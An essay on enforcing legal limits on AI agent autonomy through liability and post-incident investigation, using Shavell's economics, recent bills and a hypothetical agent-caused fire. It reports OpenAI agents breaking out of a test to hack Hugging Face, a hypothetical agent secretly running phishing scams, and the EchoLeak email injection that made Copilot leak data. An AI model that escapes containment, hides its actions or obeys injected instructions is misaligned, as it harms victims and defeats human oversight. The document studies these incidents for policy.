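# Enforcing limits on AI autonomy through liability and investigation after incidents

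## Autonomy limits and two ways to enforce them

An autonomy limit is a legal rule that forbids AI systems from carrying out certain actions, or tasks beyond a certain length, unless a person directs or approves them. Proposals for such limits respond to the spread of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a long series of actions with little human oversight. Companies and individuals already use agents to write software, conduct business and handle personal errands, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt describe in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses how to pursue it and can act in ways the user didn't expect. For example, *The Times* reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

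A government could enforce an autonomy limit in two broad ways. It could monitor AI use constantly and step in when it saw a violation. Or it could wait until something went wrong, investigate, and impose liability and heavy penalties on whoever broke the rule. The second approach costs less and is less intrusive, but it depends on violations coming to light, on violators being able to pay, and on harms being small enough to put right.

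### What the limit would forbid

The physicist Anthony Aguirre offers a usable test for autonomy in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AI that is general, autonomous and smarter than people. He defines a system as having "strong autonomy" if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving vehicles and financial trading bots meet this test, but image classifiers and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, do not. Aguirre uses the test to set licensing and liability rules, and does not propose banning systems for autonomy alone.

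His test is based on what a system can do. Read literally, it would now cover almost every leading language model, because a programmer can connect one to a browser and a bank account in an afternoon. An autonomy limit is narrower because it leaves the model legal and only forbids people from running it unsupervised on the listed tasks.

The word "significant" makes the test hard to apply. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper definition, under which an AI system is fully autonomous when it can make decisions and put them into effect without human approval. The paper also recognises a weakness in this definition, since the human approver may come to rubber-stamp whatever the system suggests.

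No jurisdiction appears to have a general ban of this kind in force. Kazakhstan came closest with a draft AI law that, according to The Times of Central Asia, would have prohibited fully autonomous systems that operate without human oversight. The law that took effect in January 2026 seems to classify systems by autonomy instead of banning them. Khamidullina, writing for the legal directory Chambers, describes a scale from low autonomy, where the software only prepares options for a person, to high autonomy. The prohibitions that Mammadov reported from the responsible ministry in *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law* (2026) cover practices such as manipulation, discrimination and emotion recognition without consent. In the European Union, most agents fall under the AI Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that they do not necessarily count as "high-risk" systems, the class that carries most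 of the Act's duties. Lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

Narrow limits on AI autonomy have begun to appear. California's governor has signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" (Hale, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026), which stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. An employer who relies *primarily* on such a system must have a person corroborate its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The legislature also passed a bill that would bar healthcare providers from using AI to perform independently the clinical work that state law reserves for licensed professionals. Most of the 2026 proposals in Congress have other aims. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders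 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner would register trusted agents and hold them to duties like those of a fiduciary (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*).

### Why a compute cap is easier to check

The best-known alternative to limiting what AI systems do is to limit the computation used to train and run them. Aguirre proposes caps of 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. So that a government could check compliance, developers would register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and whoever holds the chips would report the total computation performed on them. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data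 from the hardware and could refuse further computation. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so the state would have few manufacturers to regulate.

The accounting has its own difficulties. For example, if a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, Aguirre would count the training of both. But the result is still a number, and it measures a physical process that needs a lot of hardware.

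An autonomy limit has no such number. A model might draft purchase orders on Tuesday and wait for an employee to approve each one, then send the orders itself on Wednesday because the employee has switched off the approval step. The weights and chips are the same, and a meter on the chips would read about the same on both days. Aguirre's cap on running speed would not help either, since an agent that places one order an hour can break an autonomy limit while using a minute fraction of 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

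Testing a model before release also settles less than one might hope, because the violation happens at run time. Whether it happens depends on the settings the user chose, the tools the agent can reach, and whether people read what they approve. The agent's behaviour can also shift as interactions accumulate, which Reed and colleagues call "runtime behavioural drift". They note that an agent can recruit other AI systems as assistants, including untrustworthy ones. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude more generally that rules built around a discrete model or system will probably miss risks that arise when people use agents in real settings.

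An enforcer therefore needs records of what the agent did and who approved it, and must get them either continuously or on demand.

### Liability for harm and penalties for the breach

Continuous surveillance means ongoing monitoring of AI computing, network traffic or use to catch violations as they happen. Supervision before harm also includes licensing, inspection and testing, but continuous surveillance is its most demanding form. After-the-fact enforcement begins only once a harm or an incident has occurred. It includes incident-triggered investigations, which carry the power to obtain evidence and open only when someone reports or suspects an incident.

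Most of the legal tools for the second approach come from accident law, which has two main rules. Negligence makes injurers pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes them pay for the harm they caused however careful they were. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, as the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008).

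Strict liability and negligence can both induce the right amount of care. Shavell writes *x* for spending on care, *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident at that level of care and *h* for the harm. The socially best level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A strictly liable firm bears that whole sum, so it chooses this level out of self-interest. A firm under negligence chooses the same level if courts set it as the standard of care, because a firm that meets the standard pays no damages.

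Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 4% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss, and a supervisor who costs $15,000 a year cuts the chance to 1%. The supervisor reduces expected harm by $30,000 a year, so the firm hires one under either strict liability or negligence. But the two rules can lead the firm to run different numbers of agents, because each supervised agent still causes $10,000 a year in expected harm. If another agent would earn $5,000 a year after the supervisor's pay, a strictly liable firm would not run it, while a firm under negligence would, and others would bear the expected $10,000 loss. Shavell calls this the problem of the activity level, and it grows with the harm that remains after reasonable care.

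Several parties often share responsibility for one loss. One company developed the AI model, another deployed it, and others may have adapted it in between. Joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of them. If a court finds a deployer 80% responsible for a $3 million loss and a developer 20%, the victim can still collect all $3 million from the developer. The developer then has to pursue the deployer for the deployer's $2.4 million share. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer bears the shortfall instead of the victim.

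The remaining tools are fines, punitive damages and criminal penalties, all of which are meant to punish. Fines go to the state. Punitive damages usually go to the victim, on top of compensation for the loss. One economic reason for them is that some injurers escape liability, so those who are held liable must pay more to maintain deterrence. Criminal penalties can include prison and require a conviction, normally on proof that the accused acted knowingly or recklessly.

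Liability for harm and a penalty for breaking the limit are separate, although both can follow from one event. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes legal intervention before an act, after an act whether or not harm follows, and after harm. A fence around a reservoir prevents people from polluting it. A hotel that operates without sprinklers can be fined even if no fire ever breaks out, but it owes damages only if a fire causes harm. A penalty for breaking an autonomy limit works like the sprinkler fine. The criminal penalties in the Human Control Over AI Act, a bill that Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce, would work the same way. People who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, and employees who disable safeguards or logging, would face prosecution, as Stan reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

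People and firms with little money are easier to deter with penalties for a risky act than with penalties only for the harm it causes. In Shavell's example, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only the harm, the person must have at least 500 to lose for the expected penalty to match the benefit, because 10% of 500 is 50. If the law punishes the act every time, assets of 50 are enough.

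This result depends largely on the authorities detecting and penalizing the act every time, even when it harms no one. If they discover the act only when harm occurs, the penalty for the act also has a 10% chance of being imposed, and the person must again have 500 to lose. If they also learn of enough near misses to detect a quarter of violations, the figure falls to 200.

### One violation under each model

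Marlow Solvents, a hypothetical firm, uses an AI agent to buy industrial solvents and resell them. In this example, the law requires a person to approve every order above $50,000. On day 1, a manager who is tired of the queue of approvals switches off the approval step.

Under continuous surveillance, the company that hosts Marlow's software sends the authorities a record of each order and each approval. By the evening of day 1, the record holds three large orders with no approval attached. The monitoring software flags them on day 2, an official telephones on day 3, and the manager turns the approval step back on on day 4. Marlow pays a fine a few weeks later. Nobody has lost anything, but every other firm that uses an agent, including the great majority that broke no rule, has been sending the same stream of records about its prices, suppliers and customers. Firms can also evade the system.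 If the manager had run a freely downloadable model on a machine in the office, there would have been no host to send the record. If he had kept the approval step and told a clerk to click through 300 orders an hour, the record would have shown an approval for every order.

After-the-fact enforcement starts more slowly. From day 1 to day 18 the authorities know nothing, and the agent trades at a profit. On day 19 the price of a solvent dips and the agent buys forty truckloads. The drums arrive on day 22. There are far too many for the warehouse, so the staff stack them in the yard. On day 23 the drums catch fire, destroying a neighbour's $3 million workshop. The fire investigators ask why so much solvent was there. On day 25 the authorities open an inquiry and order Marlow to preserve the agent's logs, its instructions and the history of its settings. By day 40 they know the approval step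 had been off since day 1.

Marlow now faces two claims. The neighbour is suing for $3 million. Under strict liability, he has to show that Marlow's operation caused the fire and what he lost. Under negligence, he must also prove that Marlow failed to take reasonable care, and the disabled approval step is good evidence of that. The state seeks a penalty for the orders that no one approved. If an alert foreman had sent the trucks away on day 22, there would have been no fire and no lawsuit from the neighbour, but the state would still have had a claim. However, it would have learned of the violation only if someone had reported the forty trucks. If the price had never dipped, the agent might have traded unsupervised for years without anyone outside Marlow finding out.

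Real agents have failed in similar but milder ways. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, where it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. An improved version at the headquarters of *The Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These losses were trivial, and they were easy to see because the people around the machine were there to watch the experiment.

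### Shavell's four considerations

The choice between acting before harm and acting after it is much older than AI agents. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the standard economic treatment, compares lawsuits after accidents with safety rules that apply in advance. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they escape suit, and what each system costs to run. The dispute over how to enforce an autonomy limit depends on the same four considerations.

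Liability has an advantage over regulation when the people who create a risk understand it better than the state does. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart must set one standard for all of them. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) shows that the best single standard suits the firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. A $50,000 approval threshold, for example, would treat a buyer of stationery and a buyer of solvents alike. Liability lets each firm decide how much care its own risk warrants. Regulation has the advantage when the state knows more, as when it has learned that an insecticide causes cancer and the users have not. With AI agents, perhaps neither the state nor those who create the risk understand it fully. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know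 how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users know how they will use the models but perhaps not how the models fail.

Liability weakens when a firm cannot pay for all the harm it does or may escape suit, and the companion model combines the two problems. A firm with assets *y*, which victims sue with probability *q* when it does harm *h*, weighs the cost of care against *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y*, rather than against the full harm. A firm that might cause $10 million of harm, owns $2 million and has an even chance of escaping suit will act as though the harm were $1 million, a tenth of the true figure. Shavell notes that even large firms can often do more harm than they could pay for. Injurers escape suit mostly where harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many victims, as with pollution. Neither problem weakens a safety rule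 that the state can enforce directly, because the firm must comply before it operates.

Liability tends to cost less to run than prevention, since a legal system that waits for harm spends nothing on the many risky acts that end well. Each case is expensive, however. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Constant prevention can cost far more. Shavell observes in the 2003 work that the state could seat a police officer beside every driver to stop each bad turn, but the expense would be absurd, so it punishes bad driving instead. Prevention costs less at a reservoir, where one fence is cheaper than guards who try to catch polluters.

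In the working-paper version of the article, Shavell (1983) considered the four together and judged existing law broadly sensible in leaving the typical accident mainly to liability and directly constraining activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

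## The case for relying on liability

Some lawyers and officials would give liability a larger role in AI than Shavell's judgment suggests, even for dangerous systems. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the fullest argument. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) wants liability to be the "backbone" of AI governance and prefers it to both detailed safety rules and licensing. He writes about harm from AI in general, but most of his argument also applies to limits on autonomy.

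### What liability offers

Companies that build AI models know more about their models' weaknesses than regulators do. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calls these companies "far better positioned" than regulators to balance safety against innovation. A company that only has to follow rules has little reason to do more than they require. If it expects to pay for accidents, it might also take precautions that no rulebook lists, such as changing the system's design, spending more on research into why models misbehave, or using a new model internally for months before selling it.

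Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, thinks that judges and state governments also lack the expertise to apply liability consistently. Weil replies that officials' lack of expertise is a reason to prefer liability, because liability makes use of the companies' expertise. This reply is stronger for strict liability than for negligence. In a negligence case, the court has to decide what reasonable care would have been, which is much the same technical question that the regulator couldn't answer. Under strict liability, the court only has to decide whether the system caused the harm and how large the loss was.

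Liability also requires less advance agreement about how dangerous AI is, because damages depend on the harm that actually occurs. Some researchers consider advanced AI an imminent threat to human existence, while others think that fear is overblown. Lawmakers who write safety rules must decide how much precaution to require before this disagreement is resolved, and Weil expects them to write rules that are too weak or too strict.

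Licensing and monitoring impose costs on every firm that uses agents, whereas a firm pays damages only if its agent hurts someone. Weil is most concerned about harm to outsiders. A customer whose agent loses money can switch to another product, but the neighbour whose workshop burned down had no dealings with Marlow Solvents and no way to demand a safer agent. Weil admits that liability leaves gaps. For example, he thinks nobody could sue over AI interference in an election, and he expects developers to spend too little on safety research that also benefits their competitors.

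Liability can cover conduct that no rule anticipated. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. An autonomy limit might not cover even a simpler case. If Marlow's agent had placed a hundred orders of $49,000 each, none would have needed approval under the $50,000 rule. The drums could still have caught fire, and the neighbour would still have had a claim under strict liability.

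Finally, a liability system leaves most users of AI alone. Officials and courts ask for a firm's records only after someone has suffered or reported a loss, but the records must exist by then. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model law, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, that would make developers keep logs of their AI systems' behaviour for at least six years. A court could hold missing logs against the developer. This is less intrusive than surveillance because the logs stay with the developer unless a dispute arises, but the developer still records what the agents do.

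### Existing law or stricter law

Supporters of liability disagree about whether the law needs to change. The Trump administration has mostly held that existing law is enough. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

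Bessent has applied this view to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he called it the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". President Trump has claimed that the government already has "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. In October his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents and remedy the harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

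Bessent also accused the leading AI companies of asking for an exemption from liability. That seems to overstate at least one of their requests. Bracken notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in his slowdown plan for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, describes the companies' request as an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. That exemption would not have stopped victims from suing. However, OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill that would have limited liability for harm from AI.

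Outside government, AEI's *The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes* makes a similar case for relying on existing law. On this view, courts should apply the usual rules on negligence, fraud and discrimination whether a person or a machine caused the harm. A company could not escape liability by saying "the AI did it", but it also would not face extra lawsuits merely for using AI.

Weil, FLI and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, want strict liability for some AI harms. Weil would have courts treat developing the most advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. FLI would write a similar rule into statute for catastrophic harm. Ohm told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that developers and deployers should be strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths linked to cyber incidents involving AI (LaCasse, *US Senate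 subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He also sees a large role for existing law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him calling the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations.

The two positions are easy to confuse because the same slogan is used for both. If creators were "liable for what they build and generate", as Bessent recommends, they would be strictly liable. Present law usually requires a victim to prove something more, so anyone who takes the phrase literally should support changing the law.

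### Why strict liability reaches further than negligence

In negligence cases, courts ask a narrow question. In Weil's example, a driver hits a pedestrian with an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way and ask whether the developer used established safety techniques. If a developer does all the standard testing and someone then tricks the model into running a huge internet scam, Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

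The activity-level problem in Shavell's model is that negligence lets a careful firm profit from an activity that does more harm than good. For example, an unsupervised agent might earn a firm $3 million a year, after the firm has paid for every precaution a court would consider reasonable, and still cause $4 million a year in expected harm to other people. Under negligence, the firm owes nothing for that harm, so it deploys the agent, and society loses $1 million a year on balance. If the firm were strictly liable, it would expect to lose that $1 million itself and would not deploy the agent.

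Strict liability also affects which product the firm chooses. If a less autonomous agent would earn $2 million and cause $1 million in expected harm, a strictly liable firm would choose it, expecting a $1 million profit. Under negligence, the firm would prefer the more autonomous agent because it would earn $3 million instead of $2 million and the firm would not pay for the harm from either agent. Strict liability can therefore discourage dangerous autonomy even where no law limits it.

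The example assumes that the firm's earnings measure the whole benefit of the agent. If customers gained another $2 million beyond what they paid, the total benefit would be $5 million, and strict liability could stop a worthwhile deployment. Weil answers that customers who value the product that much will pay higher prices, which would cover the damages. This seems right when a firm can raise its prices, but less so when much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers.

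The firm must also estimate the risk correctly. If its managers put the expected harm at $400,000 instead of $4 million, they will deploy the agent under either rule. Liability therefore relies on the judgement of the people who stand to profit, even though it does not require society to agree about the risk. Compulsory insurance could add an insurer's estimate. A firm also has no financial incentive to prevent further harm once the damages would bankrupt it, so Weil wants punitive damages for near misses.

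An autonomy limit would narrow the gap between the two rules. American courts commonly treat breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, or at least as evidence of it, when the statute aims to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the law required approval for large orders, Marlow's neighbour could show that nobody approved the orders and that the lack of approval led to the fire, without needing experts to debate what a careful firm does with its agents. The gap would remain for firms that obeyed the limit and still caused harm.

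### Doubts about present law

The most specific doubt concerns criminal law. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. In the Hugging Face incident, prosecutors would presumably have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Trump's claim to ample criminal power therefore looks doubtful for the incidents that have caused the most alarm. Ohm replies that civil law offers other routes, including state accident law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices.

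Weil doubts that civil law covers every case either. He told Bloomberg that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. In his phishing example, the user had no reason to expect the crime and could not have detected it. The victims would have to prove that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have prevented their losses, and there may be no such precaution. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to address such cases. The bill would make the developer liable if victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor anyone who adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the wrong depends on a state of mind, the court would presume that the system had the state of mind the court would infer in a human,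 unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

Judges could adopt strict liability without a new statute. But in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo says they are unlikely to if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove negligence while norms about reasonable safety practice are still forming. Calo adds that negligence liability can still push companies toward better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

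The traditional doctrine partly supports both Calo and Weil. It covers uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when people take care. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a court might accept the comparison with dynamite in their case. Using an AI agent to buy supplies is now an ordinary business activity, and a court would probably treat it as one. Without new legislation, strict liability therefore seems least likely for deployers, who usually decide whether an agent runs unsupervised.

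Product liability law might offer another route. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The decision did not establish that the developer must pay. Plaintiffs in about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI blame ChatGPT for harms including deaths and mental distress.

It is also unclear how developers and deployers should share the blame. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Bloomberg that the law is not yet settled on whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do. Axios describes a business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud company's computers and harms another firm. The business, the model's developer or the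 cloud company might have to pay.

Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, thinks these problems are manageable. She would usually place the main responsibility on frontier developers, with a share for hosts and deployers whose choices contributed to the harm. She also doubts that victims always need to understand how a model works internally. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone. The inference is harder when an agent makes an unwise purchase, because careful human buyers make them too.

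### The bills and statutes compared

Most of the new proposals would ease the victim's burden of proof, but they do it in different ways.

The Future of Life Institute has drafted two model laws. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters above a set size. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act has no size threshold, but victims would have to show that the AI model was defective.

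Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would amend the hacking statute. The most detailed account of the bill's terms is 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, which is in Chinese. Operators and developers would face both civil and criminal liability. Developers would be liable if they should have known what their agent could do and failed to take reasonable precautions, a standard close to negligence and unusually low for a crime.

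Hawley is also a sponsor, with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, of the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, which would create federal product liability claims for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty. Despite the product liability label, a victim alleging defective design would ordinarily have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design, according to the bill text on congress.wiki. The victim could instead argue that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", or ask the court to infer a defect because such incidents ordinarily result from one, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.

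California already has a narrower law, AB 316. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI. Axios expects the change to make it easier to win compensation for defective commercial AI software. In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

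| Instrument | Who pays | For what | What the victim must prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI catastrophic harm bill | Frontier developers | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | The model caused the harm | Model law, July 2026 |
| FLI product liability bill | Developers, distributors and deployers who contributed to the harm | Harm from a defective frontier model | Defect and causation | Model law for states |
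| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | No need to prove lack of reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Hacking by agents | Operator knew the agent would recklessly cause damage; developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known the agent could hack | Announced October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Harm from AI products | Usually lack of reasonable care, or a defect | In the Senate since September 2025 |
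| California AB 316 | Whoever is liable under other law | Harm that other law covers | The same as under other law | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly manufacturers | Death, injury, and loss of private property or data | Defect and causation, which courts may presume in hard cases | Member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Whoever was at fault | Harm that national law covers | Fault, with help on causation | Withdrawn in 2025 |

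Another Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The prospects for any of these federal bills are uncertain. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the September hearing stayed closer to the president's position and stressed competition with China. Weil thinks such worries about innovation are overstated, because an industry as valuable as its supporters expect could pay for the harm it causes.

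### Who would pay for the Marlow fire

Marlow's $3 million fire is a useful test because it began when a deployer switched off human approval. FLI's catastrophic harm bill would not apply to a loss that small. Even in a catastrophe, the bill would exempt Marlow as a deployer and make the developer pay. That could still discourage violations, since a developer facing that liability might sell agents whose approval step customers cannot switch off. Developers who release a model's weights for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, but would have much less control over what users did.

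FLI's product liability bill comes closest to treating human control as a legal standard. To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what it was doing. For models that work interactively under human direction, the relevant controls include approval of each action. The bill also accounts for controls that exist but are impractical to use. Marlow's neighbour could therefore argue that the approval queue was so tedious that managers were bound to switch it off. If the court agreed, he could recover the full $3 million from either Marlow or the developer, as long as each had contributed to the fire.

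Marlow might escape liability under the AI LEAD Act. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and using a switch that the developer provided may be neither. If it is neither, and the developer is in court and solvent, the judge would have to dismiss Marlow from the federal case. The neighbour could probably still sue Marlow for negligence under state law, because the act overrides state law only where the two conflict.

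The other instruments would not add much. The draft CLAIM Act targets the developer. The AI Agent Accountability Act covers hacking, and Marlow's agent only bought solvents. In California, AB 316 would stop Marlow from arguing that the agent bought the forty truckloads on its own, but the neighbour would still have to prove his case under ordinary law. The EU directive excludes property used only for business, so it would probably not cover a workshop.

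The neighbour's best claim against Marlow for a violation like this one is ordinary negligence, and an autonomy limit would make it easier to prove. But none of the instruments in the table would penalise Marlow for the three weeks before the fire, when its agent traded unsupervised and harmed nobody, so doing that would require the separate penalty for breaking the limit.

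## The case for investigating after incidents

Lawsuits are an unreliable way to find out whether a firm broke an autonomy limit. Marlow's neighbour will probably sue over his workshop, but he may settle and agree to keep the evidence private. And no one has grounds to sue over a harmless breach. An investigation after an incident can address both problems, because officials can pursue harmless breaches and publish what went wrong.

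Publishing the findings of investigations also helps later victims win negligence claims. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a body of incident reports would help courts tell foreseeable failures from novel ones. Once officials have published a finding that managers switch off slow approval queues, a firm whose managers do the same will struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen the problem.

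### From the first report to the stop order

After an incident, someone has to report it, and the firm has to preserve the evidence. An investigator with legal powers then obtains the evidence and works out the cause, and the authorities impose a sanction or order the firm to stop. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers most of these steps for the largest AI companies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI confirmed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. Rep. Lieu's office says the bill requires reports and forensic records "so we actually learn from failures".

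The bill would give a company 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony. After determining that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to suspend accounts, cut off users or shut the system down. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data a system records about its own operation), and officials would verify that the company had obeyed. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's rules and $20 million a day for defying an order.

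Under this scheme, the duty to keep weights and telemetry begins only when the Secretary issues an order, and by then the company may have deleted some of the evidence on its normal schedule. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends specifying in advance which data developers must preserve.

The bill also doesn't require anyone to explain why the system failed. The Secretary would only have to tell Congress what he had ordered and on what grounds. Voluntary federal guidance goes further. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices, from monitoring to public disclosure, and Hoefer notes that it includes root-cause analysis and tamper-resistant logs. Under this guidance, though, the company would investigate itself. GovAI wants independent investigations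 of serious incidents and near misses. It found that the limited, voluntary inquiries into the Hugging Face breach produced useful lessons but left important questions open.

The bill fines a company for failing to report, maintain an off switch or obey an order. A company that did all three would owe nothing under the bill for the incident itself. An investigation could still supply the proof needed to penalize the company separately for breaking an autonomy limit.

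### What an investigator of an agent needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow a method from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. Some causes lie in how the developer trained and built the agent, and others in the situation, such as an unclear instruction or a web page with hostile text. The last cause in the chain is what they call a "cognitive error", in which the agent overlooks something, misinterprets it, chooses badly or carries out a good choice badly. The term describes flaws an investigator can observe in the agent's behaviour, and does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

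To find out which causes contributed, the investigator needs the activity logs, which record everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it. These timestamped logs include the instructions, the material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. The investigator needs the system's documentation, especially the exact version and a history of changes, and may need access to the model itself to rerun the incident. The investigator also needs records of the agent's tools, showing what the agent had permission to do, how it got that permission, what it tried and what errors came back.

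Public accounts of an incident rarely contain much of the information needed to explain it. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. From the public advisories on this flaw, known as EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The model's written reasoning might settle that, although such reasoning does not always match the process that produced an action.

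At Marlow, the investigator would start with the settings history. It shows that someone using the manager's account switched off the approval step on day 1, which is enough to prove the breach. It is harder to explain why the agent bought forty truckloads. Suppose the activity log for day 19 contains the fall in price, a standing instruction to buy when solvent is cheap, and a page of reasoning about resale profits that doesn't mention storage. The tool records show that the agent could place orders but could not see the warehouse inventory. The developer's change history rules out a recent update as the cause.

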